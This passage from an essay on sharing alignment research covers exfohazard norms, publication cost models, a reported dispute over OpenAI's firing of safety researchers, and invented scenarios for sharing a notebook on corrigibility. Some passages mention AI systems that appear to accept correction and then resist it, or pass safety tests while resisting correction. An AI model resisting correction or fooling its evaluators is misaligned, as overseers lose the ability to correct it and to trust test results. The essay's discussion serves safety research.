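But outsiders have to see the work before they can judge it. If five insiders consult three outsiders, and any of the eight can release the result on their own judgement, the chance of a wrongful release rises from 41% to 57%. The outsiders should therefore agree to be bound by the group's decision before they read anything. They may also be too cautious, since people would blame them for a harmful release but would never hear about a useful one they had prevented. And if the company chooses its reviewers, it will probably choose people who share its views.

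### Passing on what someone else considers dangerous

A circle like this needs a rule for information that only some members think is dangerous to spread. An "exfohazard" is information that is safe for one person to know but dangerous if it spreads widely. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that if a colleague tells you an idea about AI that they consider an exfohazard, you shouldn't repeat it, even to refute it, and even if you think it is obvious nonsense.

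Alignment researchers disagree about where the danger lies, and whoever is right looks wrong to nearly everyone else. The argument is that if everyone repeats whatever they personally consider harmless, either the dangerous ideas will get out along with the rest, or researchers will foresee this and talk only to people who already agree with them.

The post makes an exception to the rule for anything you already knew or later find out by yourself. Otherwise, a stranger could forbid you to mention birds by telling you that birds are an exfohazard. Telling you a secret still doesn't make you more likely to spread it, so people can tell you things fairly safely. The post admits a weakness here, because a secret might steer your research without your noticing until you "discover" it on your own.

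One reader objected that the rule lets strangers decide what you can share. If Alice tells you about her research and Bob thinks it is dangerous, the reader saw no reason to defer to Bob, since some people think everything is dangerous. The post's author replied that only the person who told you decides, which here is Alice. The reader accepted this but said it made the rule close to the ordinary one of keeping a secret when asked. The reader then restated the rule more exactly, saying that you shouldn't tell anyone something before the date you would have known it without being told. Another commenter gave the example of an idea you would have found yourself a week later, which you would have to keep quiet for only a week.

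This version is sensible, but nobody can be sure when they would have thought of something. Here too, it would help to have a dated record. Before the company's engineers open the notebook, they could write down what they already know about systems that accept correction and give a sealed copy to a third party. If they later publish something similar, both sides can check whether it was in the sealed copy. However, the rule only restricts what people repeat, so an engineer could keep the secret and still use it to build a more powerful system.

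### Should individuals publish at all?

Most people with an idea about alignment don't belong to a network or have a review board. One LessWrong author advised such people to stop publishing ideas about AI and to discuss them only in private with alignment researchers they trust. The author argued that any design for an aligned system is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, and that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful systems than safe ones. The author considered even a small harmful effect a reason not to post, and added that repeating a known idea could do harm by drawing attention to it. The author admitted that there was nowhere to share such work privately and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves.

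In the discussion that followed, the author was less strict, saying that research on what an AI system should aim for, as opposed to how to make it aim there, tends to be good to publish. The examples included embedded agency, infra-Bayesianism and corrigibility, which is the study of systems that accept correction. So even on this view, the four researchers could probably publish their incomplete argument. Another reader doubted the exception because studying agency might also contribute slightly to capabilities.

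Critics had a numerical argument for publishing. Suppose ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities research would speed up by about 10%, so what they contribute by accident should speed it up by less. But if they stopped publishing, their own work might slow down by half. The argument holds unless safety research is much more useful for capabilities than research aimed directly at capabilities, as some people think RLHF was. The critics also thought that frightened researchers overrate their own ideas, because someone too scared to test an idea never finds out that it doesn't work.

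Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was mainly concerned about newcomers in his reply to *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a cautious post by someone new to the field. ("Prosaic" alignment means aligning systems built with current methods, and "s-risk" means the risk of suffering on a vast scale.) The post's author had found it inconsistent to be excited by an idea while writing it but call it insignificant when deciding whether to publish. The post says researchers should consider whether their work will help capabilities more than alignment, whether it will make AI more commercially attractive, and whether a partly aligned system might cause more suffering than an unaligned one.

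For the first of these, the post adapts a model by Christiano. A is the fraction of AI researchers who work on safety. B is how much they speed up capabilities by accident, as a fraction of how much they would if they tried. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety by a month. The accidental harm, as a share of the benefit, is then A × B × C. Christiano suggested 1% to 10% for A, about 10% for B and about 10 for C, so the harm cancels 1% to 10% of the benefit. If A were 10% and B were 100%, the harm would cancel all of it.

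These are rough guesses about the whole field. To judge a single paper, a researcher has to guess all three numbers again, and according to the post, reliable figures are almost impossible to find. Nanda called these questions "ridiculously hard" and said he struggled to answer them about his own work. In his experience, beginners worry far too much about the harm of publishing, become anxious and often leave the field. A beginner's first idea is very likely to be wrong, and people improve by being wrong repeatedly.

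The author replied that publishing a dangerous idea is irreversible, and that a beginner could at least show it to someone more experienced first. Nanda answered that nearly every comment on the internet is irreversible, so what matters is how large the harm is likely to be. He added that having to ask puts people off, and that he would publish fewer posts himself if he had to run each one past a leading researcher.

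The author later wrote in a note at the top of the post that they no longer strongly supported it and that they agreed with Nanda. They wrote that they had been too new to judge which research was dangerous, and that trying never to advance capabilities, even slightly, had held back their own progress. They still thought it right to withhold research that plainly advances capabilities.

Nanda's advice suits beginners, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose one first project in a thousand is dangerous, and beginners worry about that one and a fifth of the harmless ones. They will then worry about roughly 200 harmless projects for every dangerous one, so their worry is almost no evidence of danger. Worry is better evidence when the work has already impressed experienced people. Nanda said that researchers in that position can ask those same people whether they are concerned. The four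 with the notebook are close to that position because a company wants their work, so they should ask someone.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even experienced researchers can be unsure what they may share. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

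The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies should avoid designs whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. METR also hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help with the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and the encrypted app Signal. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt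 to disappear. A week later the company fired all three.

OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express (2026), it referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It also said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

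The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it first. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The three wrote in an open letter that board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also denied being the source for The Information, as did Greenblatt.

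Neither side disputes that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, that some of the messages were set to disappear, or that Wang had access to the executive's email. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. The public doesn't know what sensitive information the company thinks the three mishandled, which written rule it thinks they broke, or who talked to The Information. Many commentators believed the researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, attributed this to OpenAI's record, but left open the possibility that the company had good reasons it couldn't share.

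Greenblatt's different roles may explain some of the confusion. He was an outside campaigner on the design of AI systems and also METR's contractor on the investigation. Permission to talk to him in one role doesn't obviously cover the other, and disappearing messages make it hard to show later which conversation took place. Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They protect conversations if a phone is stolen, but they also destroy evidence that might have cleared him.

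OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to *openai 8 the right to warn*, he shared it six months before he was fired, and he said the company told him that a memo about security was why it fired him rather than just warning him.

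The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic had just made such a rule for METR, under which Anthropic employees should share information except in certain categories, one of which is model architecture. The exceptions may keep useful facts from METR, but employees can at least tell which facts those are. If people who believe they have permission can lose their jobs for sharing, others will refuse to share even what they are allowed to, and a single nervous employee can then block sharing.

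On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a reason to fire them, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They wanted answers by 13 November.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Apollo's staff can discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees and must keep records of formal conversations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information,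 but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

These terms answer some of the questions that the dismissals raised, but they give narrower access than Altman had promised in September. Clear rules about who may talk also don't settle how much they may reveal, and in early December the two sides were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was not giving the access it had agreed to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

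### Three requests for the notebook

Suppose the four researchers agree to share the notebook only if at least three of them approve the request. If each misjudges 10% of requests, independently of the others, the group will approve about 0.4% of harmful requests and refuse about 5% of useful ones. They then receive three requests. The details are invented, except for the company's wish to use the theory this year.

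**A university theorist** asks for the incomplete argument about correction. She has published several papers on embedded agency, which shows more than a professed interest. She once retracted a theorem of her own after finding a mistake nobody else had noticed, which is good evidence of a security mindset. She takes no money from AI companies and makes all her work freely available, so she seems committed to the common good. MIRI's conditions favour sharing with her, although the theory is far from distilled.

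The researchers should send her the argument and the definitions it depends on. She isn't building anything, so a mistake in the argument can't mislead her into releasing an unsafe system, and she is less likely than the four to share their blind spots. The main risk, which MIRI's conditions leave out, is that she talks about everything with her two doctoral students, who need publications. The researchers should ask her to check with them before telling the students, and set a date after which she can publish her own work on the gap. She could also record what she already knows before reading the argument, so that they don't later dispute whose idea was whose.

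**The AI developer** wants to use the theory this year. Its engineers quickly find the flaw in a rejected definition, and it lets one of them spend a month reading deconfusion research. These are good evidence of a security mindset and real interest. But its managers want the right to use the theory in any product and to drop any precaution they think it makes unnecessary. Those terms are hard to reconcile with a commitment to the common good, so MIRI's conditions weigh against sharing.

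The engineers seem likely to use the work well, so rather than refuse and leave them with nothing, the researchers could give them a list of ways a system might appear to accept correction and then resist it. The list would give the company more reasons for caution and very little to build with. If the managers later agree to a contract that keeps the precautions in place, the researchers can send the argument to three named engineers, but they should still hold back anything that an engineer could easily turn into a training method.

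**A government institute** tests AI systems before release and wants to check developers' claims that their systems accept correction. It has a legal duty to protect the public, and its staff spend their days trying to make systems fail. But it has no interest in deconfusion and wants tests it can run by spring. MIRI requires all three conditions to hold, so its answer would again be no.

The condition about interest gives the wrong answer here. It guards against recipients who would take the part that can be built and ignore the warnings, but the institute mainly wants the warnings. The researchers should send the institute their rejected definitions, each with the example that broke it, but nothing else from the notebook. They should also state in writing that a system can pass every test based on these examples and still resist correction, because a developer may be tempted to present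 a pass as proof.

The institute may have to show what it receives to other parts of the government, including intelligence agencies, or release it under a freedom-of-information law. A new government could also change the institute's purpose. The researchers should ask about this before they send anything. Three of the four should agree on the answer, even if the official who calls is a friend of the fourth.
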